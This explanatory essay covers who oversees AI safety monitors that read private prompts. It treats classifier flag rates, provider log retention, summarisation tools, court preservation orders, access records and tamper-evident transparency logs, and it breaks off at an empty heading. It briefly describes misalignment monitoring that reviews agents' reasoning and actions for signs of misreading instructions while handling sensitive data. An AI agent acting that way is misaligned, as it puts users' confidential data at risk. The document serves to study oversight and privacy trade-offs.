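# Who oversees AI safety monitors that must read sensitive data

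## Why a safety monitor must read private data, and what checking it involves

An AI safety monitor is an automated system or a person that reads what people send to an AI model, and what the model writes or does in return, to detect misuse or dangerous behaviour. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen the traffic to their models, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models. That traffic includes much that people would not show a stranger, such as symptoms, draft contracts, unreleased source code and quarrels with a former partner. A monitor needs access to it to pick out the rare user who is planning an attack, but that access creates another place from which private material can escape, and the monitor's owner can use it to look for things other than attacks. Somebody therefore has to check the monitor, preferably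 without creating a further risk that private data will leak or be misused.

### The parties

The user is the person typing. The customer is an organisation that pays for access to a model and often builds it into its own software. A customer such as a hospital or a bank holds other people's confidential information as well as its own, and has made promises about how it will handle that information. The AI provider supplies the model and usually writes and runs the monitor too. An auditor is an outside party that checks the model, the monitor or the provider's claims about either, and may need to see some of the protected material.

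The state both writes the privacy rules and asks for the records. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) explains that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications but leaves wide exceptions, including consent, the ordinary course of business and emergencies. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that US and Canadian statutes allow, but do not require, providers to tell the authorities about threats to life they come across. US law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, though not to search for it. De Mello Barreto notes that this kind of duty may discourage companies from looking, since they must report only what they discover.

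The law on police demands for chat records is less settled. Under an older line of Supreme Court cases, people generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a third party such as a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone location data, gave more weight to how revealing the data are, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than location data. IAPP's *The Legal Landscape for Law Enforcement Demands for User AI Prompts* (2026), a conference session held that March, treated the question as open.

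### What a classifier does, and what follows a flag

Most monitoring starts with a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category such as "harmful" or "harmless". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised a classifier for its model Claude Fable 5. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. They then developed training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on those examples. The rules set the monitor's scope, the stated list of things it may look for.

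A safety monitor reads the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both. It typically gives the text a score and, if the score passes a threshold, flags the text as content that may break a rule. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also produces more false positives, which are flags on innocent content. Anthropic chose to err heavily on the side of false positives and launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. In Anthropic's tests, the rewritten rules of August 2026 cut those blocks by about 85%.

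A reply can look innocent until one sees the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes classifiers, built for Anthropic, that read each reply together with its prompt. To save computing power, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate second stage. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Although the system stops few exchanges, its first stage still processes all of them.

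Monitors also cover AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In what OpenAI calls misalignment monitoring, it reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions, for instance while transferring sensitive data. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI applies this to all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra outside the company, and that doing so takes significant computing power. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, that a flag does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The review runs while the agent works, so the agent may have finished the action before the flag arrives.

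A flagged request can lead to anything from a short delay to a police referral. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for businesses that build on GPT-5 and later models, the system may hold back a reply while it runs further checks. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user, and currently cannot lift that block. Fable 5 instead passes a flagged biology request to a less capable model. Some flags go to human reviewers, and a few of those go on to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

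Encryption does not stop a safety monitor from reading private data if the monitor has the key. A key is a secret number that a program uses to scramble and unscramble data. Only someone with the key can recover the plaintext, which is the content in readable form. Encryption in transit protects data as it travels between two computers, such as a customer's and the provider's. It keeps out eavesdroppers on the network but not the provider, whose computer unscrambles the data on arrival. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so someone who steals the disk cannot read its contents. Any program with the key can still read the data, and the key holder decides which programs have it.

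De Mello Barreto observes that most commercial AI systems process their inputs as unencrypted text. The provider's machines therefore hold that text at least briefly, whether or not anyone monitors it. Monitoring affects how many programs and people can read it, and for how long. Engineers can limit this access, for example with trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read.

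### Four requests at one bank

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss harm that somebody has spread over many exchanges. In an invented example, a bank's staff use an AI model for everyday work. On Monday, someone using a branch office account asks for a summary of the manual for the bank's remote-access software. On Tuesday, someone using a billing department account asks for a polite note to the help desk about a lost phone and a new login code. On Wednesday, someone using an IT account pastes in a list of servers and asks for a table showing which ones handle payments. On Thursday, someone using a fourth account asks how banks usually staff their operations desks over a public holiday.

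All four requests come from one intruder who has stolen all four passwords. Read in order, they show preparations to break into the bank's payment system over the long weekend. But bank employees make requests like these every week, so a good classifier should let all four through.

To find the pattern, a monitor has to compare the four requests and have some sign that the accounts are linked, so somebody must keep the requests for several days. The monitor also has to read the rest of the bank's traffic, including the loan officer's notes on a client's divorce and the draft announcement of a merger, because nobody knows in advance which four requests will matter.

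Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that detecting some misuse requires comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that its classifiers can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only this way, so the company keeps the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise points to people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. The companies' remedies differ, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports. OpenAI wants to compare requests automatically, without letting its staff see the content.

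Even the four requests together do not prove an attack. The bank may have hired a security firm to test its defences, and the testers would ask for much the same help. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The bank can answer that with a phone call, but the provider has only the text and whatever it knows about the accounts.

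### Why most flagged conversations are innocent

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Reviewers who read every flag read about 10,100 conversations and find 99 harmful ones. Roughly 99% of what they read is innocent.

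Most of these flags are wrong because harm is rare, not because the classifier is bad. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of innocent ones that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching every harmful conversation would add only one correct flag to the 99. For about half the flags to be correct, either the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.001%, or harm would have to be a hundred times more common, at 1 in 1,000.

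Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in a real system, which would mean 5,000 flags on 10 million conversations. Assuming, for a rough estimate, that only 100 of those conversations are harmful, at least 98% of the flags would be wrong, even if the system caught every harmful conversation. Their classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a provider that also screens for hacking and violence would get more flags.

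A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged conversations that a person reads. It doesn't protect the privacy of the conversations that person still reads, which are probably not a random sample. The innocent people whose words trigger a classifier are likely to include nurses asking about overdoses, novelists writing about a poisoning and the bank's own security team.

### The dispute over privacy and safety

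Canadian police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that the account had gone to human review and that the company banned it in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". It has since loosened its criteria for referral and would refer the same account today. People who want more monitoring cite such cases with good reason, but here the monitor did detect the account, and the decision that looks wrong in hindsight came after people had read the conversations.

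In a Florida case, by contrast, an automated flag led to human review and then a report to the FBI. A Goldman Sachs analyst had typed detailed plans to kill a former girlfriend into ChatGPT, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the *Palm Beach Post*. Police arrested the analyst in May 2026, and the analyst pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Huxiu also raises the worry that people who fear being reported will stop confiding, including some who badly need help.

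Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, argues that users who are unsure whether a conversation is confidential either censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses, or disclose too much because they wrongly assume it is confidential. Christakis found "structural opacity" in the major providers' practices, not widespread abuse. OpenAI argues that a rule letting the provider keep customers' content conflicts with many business customers' own security obligations. The Next Web reports that Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to carry real business risk, but adopted it anyway.

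OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safety monitoring can conflict with privacy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to talks with a doctor or lawyer. He made an exception for automated monitoring, with possible human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to life. IAPP's *ChatGPT, Claude, North* (2026) listed lawyers for both companies on a panel in Washington on 30 March 2026. Whitford (2026), in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, reported that Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, said that day that the tension between safety and privacy was among the "hardest questions" that come up in the work every day. Danielle Kehl, senior counsel at OpenAI, said the two issues were "converging" in policy debates about young people.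 For teenagers, Altman wrote, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

### Four questions and three ways to fail

Someone can accept that monitoring is necessary and still want to know what a particular monitor does. Four questions get at most of it:

1. Who can read the plaintext?
2. What leaves the system?
3. Who can change the scope?
4. How can an outsider verify the answers?

OpenAI says its personnel will have no access to customer content under its new system. That promise covers only people, and automated systems still process the content. A full account of access to plaintext also has to cover those systems and who controls them.

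The data that leaves may be only an alert with a category and a severity, which is all OpenAI says it will receive under that system unless the customer shares more. In other cases, much more can leave. OpenAI tells developers that its standard monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and in the Florida case the chat logs reached a sheriff's office. Even from an alert alone, the provider could learn that the invented bank has set off a high-severity intrusion warning, which the bank might not want its competitors or depositors to know.

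The provider usually decides what a monitor looks for. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the cyber activities that its classifiers should block, and says it may add or remove items. Its biology rewrite narrowed what the classifier caught, and a similar edit could widen it. De Mello Barreto suggests protections for any monitoring a government might mandate, including independent boards to check that its scope doesn't gradually expand and a right for users to sue if their data is improperly accessed or shared.

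Verification is harder because so much of the evidence comes from the company being examined. As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure of 200 police referrals, so a reader cannot tell whether it is high or low. The alerts that business customers receive from misalignment monitoring do not help much either, because OpenAI cautions that they are not a complete audit history.

The answers concern three separate failures. A monitor leaks when content it has read reaches someone who should not have it, such as a thief who copies the log or a reviewer who browses it out of curiosity. A monitor can also serve another purpose without leaking anything. If the provider quietly added "plans to switch to a competitor" to the list of things to look for at the bank, the access controls would still work and the classifier might perform very well. Finally, a monitor may not do what its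 owner claims. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, O'Leary acknowledged.

Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. If only the bank holds the key to its stored conversations, a thief at the provider cannot read them from the disk, but the bank still does not know whether the classifier would notice the four stolen accounts. Testing the classifier with planted intrusions could show whether it would, but not who else had been reading the loan officer's notes.

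## Monitoring logs kept by the AI provider

The simplest way for a provider to compare requests made on different days is to store them. The provider keeps every prompt and reply, and its classifiers scan the stored text individually and in groups. A small number of approved reviewers may open anything a classifier flags. The provider deletes unflagged text after a set period.

Consumer chatbots already worked roughly like this. Many business customers were exempt under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that exemption for its most capable models, and it disclosed much of the detail of the arrangement when defending the decision.

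### Anthropic's 30-day rule

According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, on 29 March 2026 staff sent the company's leadership a report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. By 5 May, Anthropic had begun a "major project" on retention for certain future models. The retention rule took effect on 9 June, the day the company released Claude Fable 5.

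Under the rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts to the covered models, and all their outputs, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule first covered Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and is available only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company added version 5.1 of both models on 31 August and version 5.2 of both on 9 November. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's other models, so customers can still use those under zero data retention (ZDR).

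Anthropic can detect the espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing requests. It also cites a simpler attack, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A reviewer has to read these attempts together to recognize the attack, because each one alone looks like an odd request that the model refused.

Anthropic gave another reason in its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Intruders had taken over customers' accounts, or the keys that customers' software uses to reach the model, and used them to attack the customers' own systems, staff and clients. Anthropic says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The invented bank with four stolen passwords is in this position. The argument is strong because the monitoring protects the same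 customer whose privacy it reduces.

It is harder to tell how much misuse the rule itself has caught. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the rule does not cover, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The company points to safeguards that greatly reduce those two models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But the two models were on sale for only about two months of that period, since a US export-control directive took them offline from 12 June to 1 July. The hijacked accounts are better evidence that comparing requests works, though only Anthropic has seen the cases.

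Stored logs also let a company check its own mistakes later. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so nobody noticed for eleven months. In that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Because Anthropic still had transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them. That classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

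### Who can open the log

Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read the retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled path. Software logs each access, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of who viewed their data.

These terms have changed since June. The original version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026) allowed employees to see a conversation only if a system had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. It also said that the reviewers' software prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading what they read. The current version drops the word "serious", gives a flag as only one example of what can lead to human review, and omits the sentence about copying.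 Data originally had to be part of a safety investigation to be kept beyond 30 days, but now a flag from an automated system is enough.

The edits show that Anthropic can change when its staff may read a customer's text by updating a help page, just as it can change what its classifiers look for. Its actual practice may not have changed, and its list of Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge something "unsafe" or a cyberattack.

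Anthropic's white paper *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review* describes the technical design. It covers how the data is used, how it is protected and when Anthropic keeps it for longer, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm Forrester. Anthropic has promised to use the data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it.

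Where the retained data is stored depends on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic says that data from customers who use Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. Data from customers who buy directly from Anthropic stays with Anthropic. A bank that uses the same model through two routes may therefore have sensitive text stored in two places.

Providers can keep flagged content much longer than 30 days. Babu reported for Reuters that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy. As a rough example, if a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and deletes ordinary ones after 30 days, it holds about 300 million of them at any time. If it also flags 0.05% of conversations, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's weapons classifier, and keeps those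 5,000 daily flags for the full two years, it will eventually hold another 5,000 × 730, or about 3.65 million, flagged conversations, nearly all of them innocent because harm is rare.

That second store is small compared with the first, but a leak from it would be more dangerous because a classifier has already gone through everyone's conversations and picked out those that look most incriminating.

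### Customers' reactions

Forrester told its clients that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out. It also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Forrester suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were therefore now closely related. The matching periods are weak evidence for that, because the order, as Forrester itself describes it, concerns access to models and not to customers' conversations.

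Lawyers had more concrete objections. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, pointed out that American lawyers have professional duties to protect clients' confidences and to understand the risks of the technology they use. A lawyer who puts privileged documents into Fable 5 must now consider that they will be stored for a month and may be reviewed by a person. Lutkus also noted Anthropic's statement that it had "instituted" logging of all human access to retained data, and asked whether anyone had tracked such access before, if the logging was new.

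Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch. Babu, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft's legal teams were reviewing the retention terms and were mainly concerned about customer data and confidential information. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* says the block applied to the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, where employees could still use the other Claude models. Microsoft's cloud service still offered Fable 5 to customers. The two decisions are compatible because a reseller's customers decide what data to send, but Microsoft's caution carried weight because it handles so much of the world's business data.

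CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5.

The rule also had supporters. Anthropic's June help page included endorsements from the chief information security officers of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Their roles may explain part of the disagreement, since security chiefs generally keep logs to help catch intruders, while legal departments have to answer for what the logs contain.

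Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that the business risk it had accepted was greatest "if competitors do not follow", a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Within a week, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect such misuse while preserving ZDR. Soon afterwards, Anthropic changed course and began developing a version in which customers can hold the logs themselves. It now offers eligible customers ZDR for a limited time, for their own internal applications, but 30-day retention remains the default for everyone else, so CX Today's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen all traffic, including traffic under ZDR.

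### Summaries in place of human reading

A provider can learn a good deal from stored conversations without having its staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of that name which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It works in stages:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
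2. A program groups the descriptions by similarity of meaning.
3. The model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a further automated check removes summaries that might still identify someone.

An analyst at the end of this process might learn that many people ask for help with condolence letters, and perhaps that this is more common in one language than another, without seeing any of the letters. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is without showing who made it. In the example of the invented bank, the loan officer's note about a client's divorce would be counted in a group with a name like "summarise meetings with clients", and the analyst would not see the note itself.

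To test the privacy protections, the researchers used an AI model to grade how much private information remained at successive stages. The amount fell sharply, and almost none was left in the final summaries. They also gave Clio thousands of artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

The privacy test measured what an analyst could learn from Clio's output. The original conversations still exist, and Clio does not stop anyone with access from reading them. Using AI models both to remove private details and to look for those that remain is also somewhat circular. A model may fail to detect that a rare illness together with a small town identifies a patient, and a similar model could make the same mistake when grading.

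In safety work, Clio is good at finding patterns that involve many accounts. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation in the network looked like a violation. But Clio's minimum group size hides a person acting alone. The bank's intruder made four dissimilar requests, which would have ended up in four large, innocent-looking groups. A summary is also not enough to ban an account. To stop the spammers, somebody had to trace the group back to the accounts behind it, which removed their anonymity.

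Anthropic also wants to automate that later stage. By January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If the system works, fewer employees will read customers' conversations, but software would still read them, and in more depth than a classifier does, because an investigation follows a suspicion from one conversation to the next.

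### How stored logs escape their purpose

Once a log exists, other people may want it for reasons unrelated to safety. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build AI products. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence of copying. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes, the order covered even chats that users had deleted. Those users had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats under the order until late September 2025.

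The newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs also wanted to examine the chats. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, but then asked to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that almost all the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order in January 2026. The court considered users sufficiently protected by the removal of identifying details and its limits on who could see the material. But removing names protects privacy less in a chat than in a table of sales figures, because people tell a chatbot where they work, what illness they have and whom they are divorcing.

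A provider may therefore intend to delete data after 30 days, but a court can order it to keep the data longer. Anthropic's terms make an exception for data that it is legally required to keep. OpenAI says the preservation order did not affect its ZDR customers because it never had their data. Customers who had to give up ZDR to use Fable 5 lost that protection.

Older monitoring systems have failed in other ways. US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap a line with a court's approval. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone companies and may have had access for months to the systems that handled those court-approved requests. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had copied some of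 the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders and had compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government and politics. China denied involvement.

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had gained access to data held by a customer service contractor. The intruder may have seen photographs of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Discord had collected this data to protect children, and the contractor had used it to review appeals from users who disputed decisions about their age. Any monitor that makes mistakes needs an appeals process, and that process may collect data more sensitive than anything the monitor read.

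A school district in Vancouver, Washington, used software called Gaggle to scan what pupils typed on school devices for signs of suicide, violence and other dangers. In 2025, reporters from *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press revealed that they had requested records about the software from the district and received access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents through links that needed no password. Pupils had written about depression, bullying and eating disorders, and some files showed conversations with AI chatbots. Gaggle later changed its system so that after 72 hours only people with an account could view such files.

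A 30-day deletion rule would have reduced the harm in some of these cases. The school would have had no old screenshots to release. The rule helps much less against an intruder who stays, since someone who copies a 30-day log every month for half a year ends up with about seven months of conversations. A strict rule for ordinary traffic would also do little to protect material like the Vancouver files, which the software had flagged as worrying, because flagged items are kept longest.

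### The cost of not looking

The Vancouver district apologised for the release but still defended the software as necessary for pupils' safety. Its position deserves serious consideration, because the people whose private files a monitor exposes can be counted, while nobody knows which deaths a monitor would have prevented where there was none. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found little evidence in 2023 of either benefits or harms from software that watches pupils for signs of suicide.

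Because OpenAI keeps ordinary users' chats, it could find and ban the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account about eight months before the February 2026 shooting, but it decided not to tell the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of forbidden material flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

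OpenAI now applies those words more loosely when deciding whether to refer a case. It accepts that a user may be about to hurt someone even if they never mention a target, a weapon or a date in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent, though parents cannot read the conversations. In April it was preparing a similar option for adults, who would name a trusted person for it to contact.

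Reviewers who read beyond the flagged message see more private text, but they are more likely to recognise that the writer is a novelist, a frightened relative or someone quoting song lyrics. Limiting reviewers to the flagged message would give these people slightly more privacy, but it would also make OpenAI more likely to ban them or send the police to their homes.

The change in the referral test has a similar drawback. If reviewers no longer need to see a target or a date, they have to infer more from tone and history, and some of their inferences will be wrong. Someone who talks to a chatbot about violent thoughts in order to resist them can look much like someone preparing an attack. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban and can restore their accounts, but it cannot withdraw a conversation that the police have already read.

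Tumbler Ridge is a weaker argument for Anthropic's rule than it may seem, because the attacker used an ordinary ChatGPT account. As far as public reports show, the Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida did too. Anthropic already kept its consumer users' conversations, so the June rule changed nothing for them. The rule applied to organisations with ZDR, where Anthropic names espionage, extortion and stolen accounts as the dangers. A successful attack on a hospital's computers could also kill people. But the case for storing a hospital's prompts depends on how often such attacks come through the accounts of similar organisations, and on how many a monitor would catch without a month of logs. Anthropic is best placed to produce those figures.

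## Records of who looked at the data

When a provider keeps a customer's prompts in a log for 30 days, the customer normally cannot tell whether anyone has opened them. Anthropic offers eligible customers Access Transparency, a record of each time somebody does. Customers can see afterwards what the company's staff read and object to it, but the record doesn't limit what staff may read.

### What the customer receives

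According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company's internal tools that can reach covered content record an event each time an employee views a message through them. The event appears in the customer's Activity Feed, alongside actions by the customer's own users and administrators. Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, according to its *API and data retention*.

An event gives the time of the access, the team that made it (such as Safeguards), the customer's organisation, the identifier of the message and a reason code. The field for the employee's email address is always empty. There are four reason codes:

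| Reason code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `safety_review` | Staff viewed the content in a usage-policy or safety investigation |
| `incident_response` | Staff viewed the content while investigating an incident that affected the customer |
| `policy_violation_investigation` | Anthropic preserved the content during an investigation of a policy violation |
| `csae_report` | Anthropic preserved the content as evidence for a child safety report |

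The message identifier is the most useful field because it matches the one that came with the model's original reply. A customer that stores these identifiers can look up exactly what the reviewer opened. Without them, it learns only that someone read a message. If the invented bank finds that Safeguards opened the loan officer's note on a client's divorce, it can ask why. If all the opened messages concerned the bank's search for a new AI supplier, it would have reason to suspect that the reviewers were no longer looking for attacks, even if every event carried the code `safety_review`.

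Without reviewers' names in the records, the customer can't tell whether ten views came from ten reviewers doing their jobs or from one who kept returning to the same client's data, and only Anthropic can check.

Events can take up to two business days to arrive, so if someone views data on Friday afternoon, the record may not appear until Tuesday. Anthropic warns customers not to use the feed as a real-time alarm.

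### How a customer can detect a rewritten record

Anthropic runs the servers behind the feed, so it could in principle delete an embarrassing event or change its reason code. The company is testing a transparency log, an append-only signed record of the same events, to make such changes detectable. Anthropic calls its internal record of reviewers' access "tamper-proof", but describes events in the transparency log as "tamper-evident". The second claim is weaker and easier to check, because it means only that the customer can detect an alteration.

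Transparency logs rely on hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The standard design works like this:

1. The log's operator hashes each event.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
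3. It repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every event below it.
4. It signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it.

Suppose the bank's log holds eight events, and the bank wants to confirm that event 3 is among them. It could download all eight and rebuild the tree, but a short inclusion proof does the same job. The bank hashes its own copy of event 3, and Anthropic supplies three more hashes:

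| The bank has | Anthropic supplies | The bank computes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of event 3 | Hash of event 4 | Hash covering events 3–4 |
| Hash covering events 3–4 | Hash covering events 1–2 | Hash covering events 1–4 |
| Hash covering events 1–4 | Hash covering events 5–8 | Root |

If the result equals the signed root, event 3 is in the log exactly as the bank received it. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of eight events (2³) needs three hashes and a log of about a million (2²⁰) needs 20.

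A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the older entries. Suppose the bank saved the signed root when the log held four events. When the log reaches eight, Anthropic sends the hash covering events 5–8. The bank hashes the saved root together with this hash and should get the new root. If someone had changed event 2, the result would not match the new root. If the bank had saved its root at six events, it would need three hashes, covering events 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three give the new one.

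This works only if the bank saves a signed root of the tree. Otherwise Anthropic could alter an event and rebuild the whole tree around it, and every new proof would still pass verification.

For a customer that already saves every event as it arrives, the main benefit of the log is Anthropic's signature, which the customer can show to others. If Anthropic later denied that a reviewer had opened a message, the customer could produce the event, the inclusion proof and the signature on the log's root.

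Transparency logs were first used for website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check it has reached the real site. A log's operator signs a promise to include a certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, explains that anyone who has seen the promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and that failure to supply one is evidence against the log.

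transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists two further checks that people often forget. The first is that everyone sees the same log. An auditor examining the bank's access records would have to compare its signed root with the bank's, in case Anthropic had shown them different versions. The second is that somebody reads the entries, because "lies can also be recorded in logs". The article compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody watches, which can help to explain a theft but cannot stop one. In the certificate system, a site's owner can recognise a certificate that the owner never requested. The bank is in a weaker position, because it can recognise the message but cannot see whether the reviewer had a good reason to open it.

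### Content that moves outside the customer's key

Some customers encrypt their stored data with a key that they control and can withdraw from the provider, called a customer-managed key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates the key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Within about an hour of the customer disabling the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data.

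Content stays under the customer's key unless Anthropic decides to preserve it, for example because a safety review has confirmed that it is severely harmful and an investigation needs it. Anthropic encrypts preserved content again outside the customer's key, so the customer can no longer cut off access to it.

The exception is sound because without it, a customer using the model for extortion could destroy the evidence by disabling its key. But the customer can't stop Anthropic from preserving a message, and may not learn of it until two business days later. If Anthropic preserves a bank's message on Monday and the bank finds out on Wednesday, disabling the key then will not affect that copy.

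When Anthropic keeps a copy of a customer's message, it sends the customer a preservation event (`cmek_preserve`) with the same fields as an access event. The customer then knows which message Anthropic kept and can raise the matter with its lawyers, but it cannot retrieve or delete the copy.

In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, preservation always followed a human review. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) clarified on 10 July that an automated safety system can also start preservation. The company added the two reason codes for preservation the same day. Software can therefore move a customer's text out of the customer's control before anyone has looked at it, although the move still produces an event.

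### What produces no record

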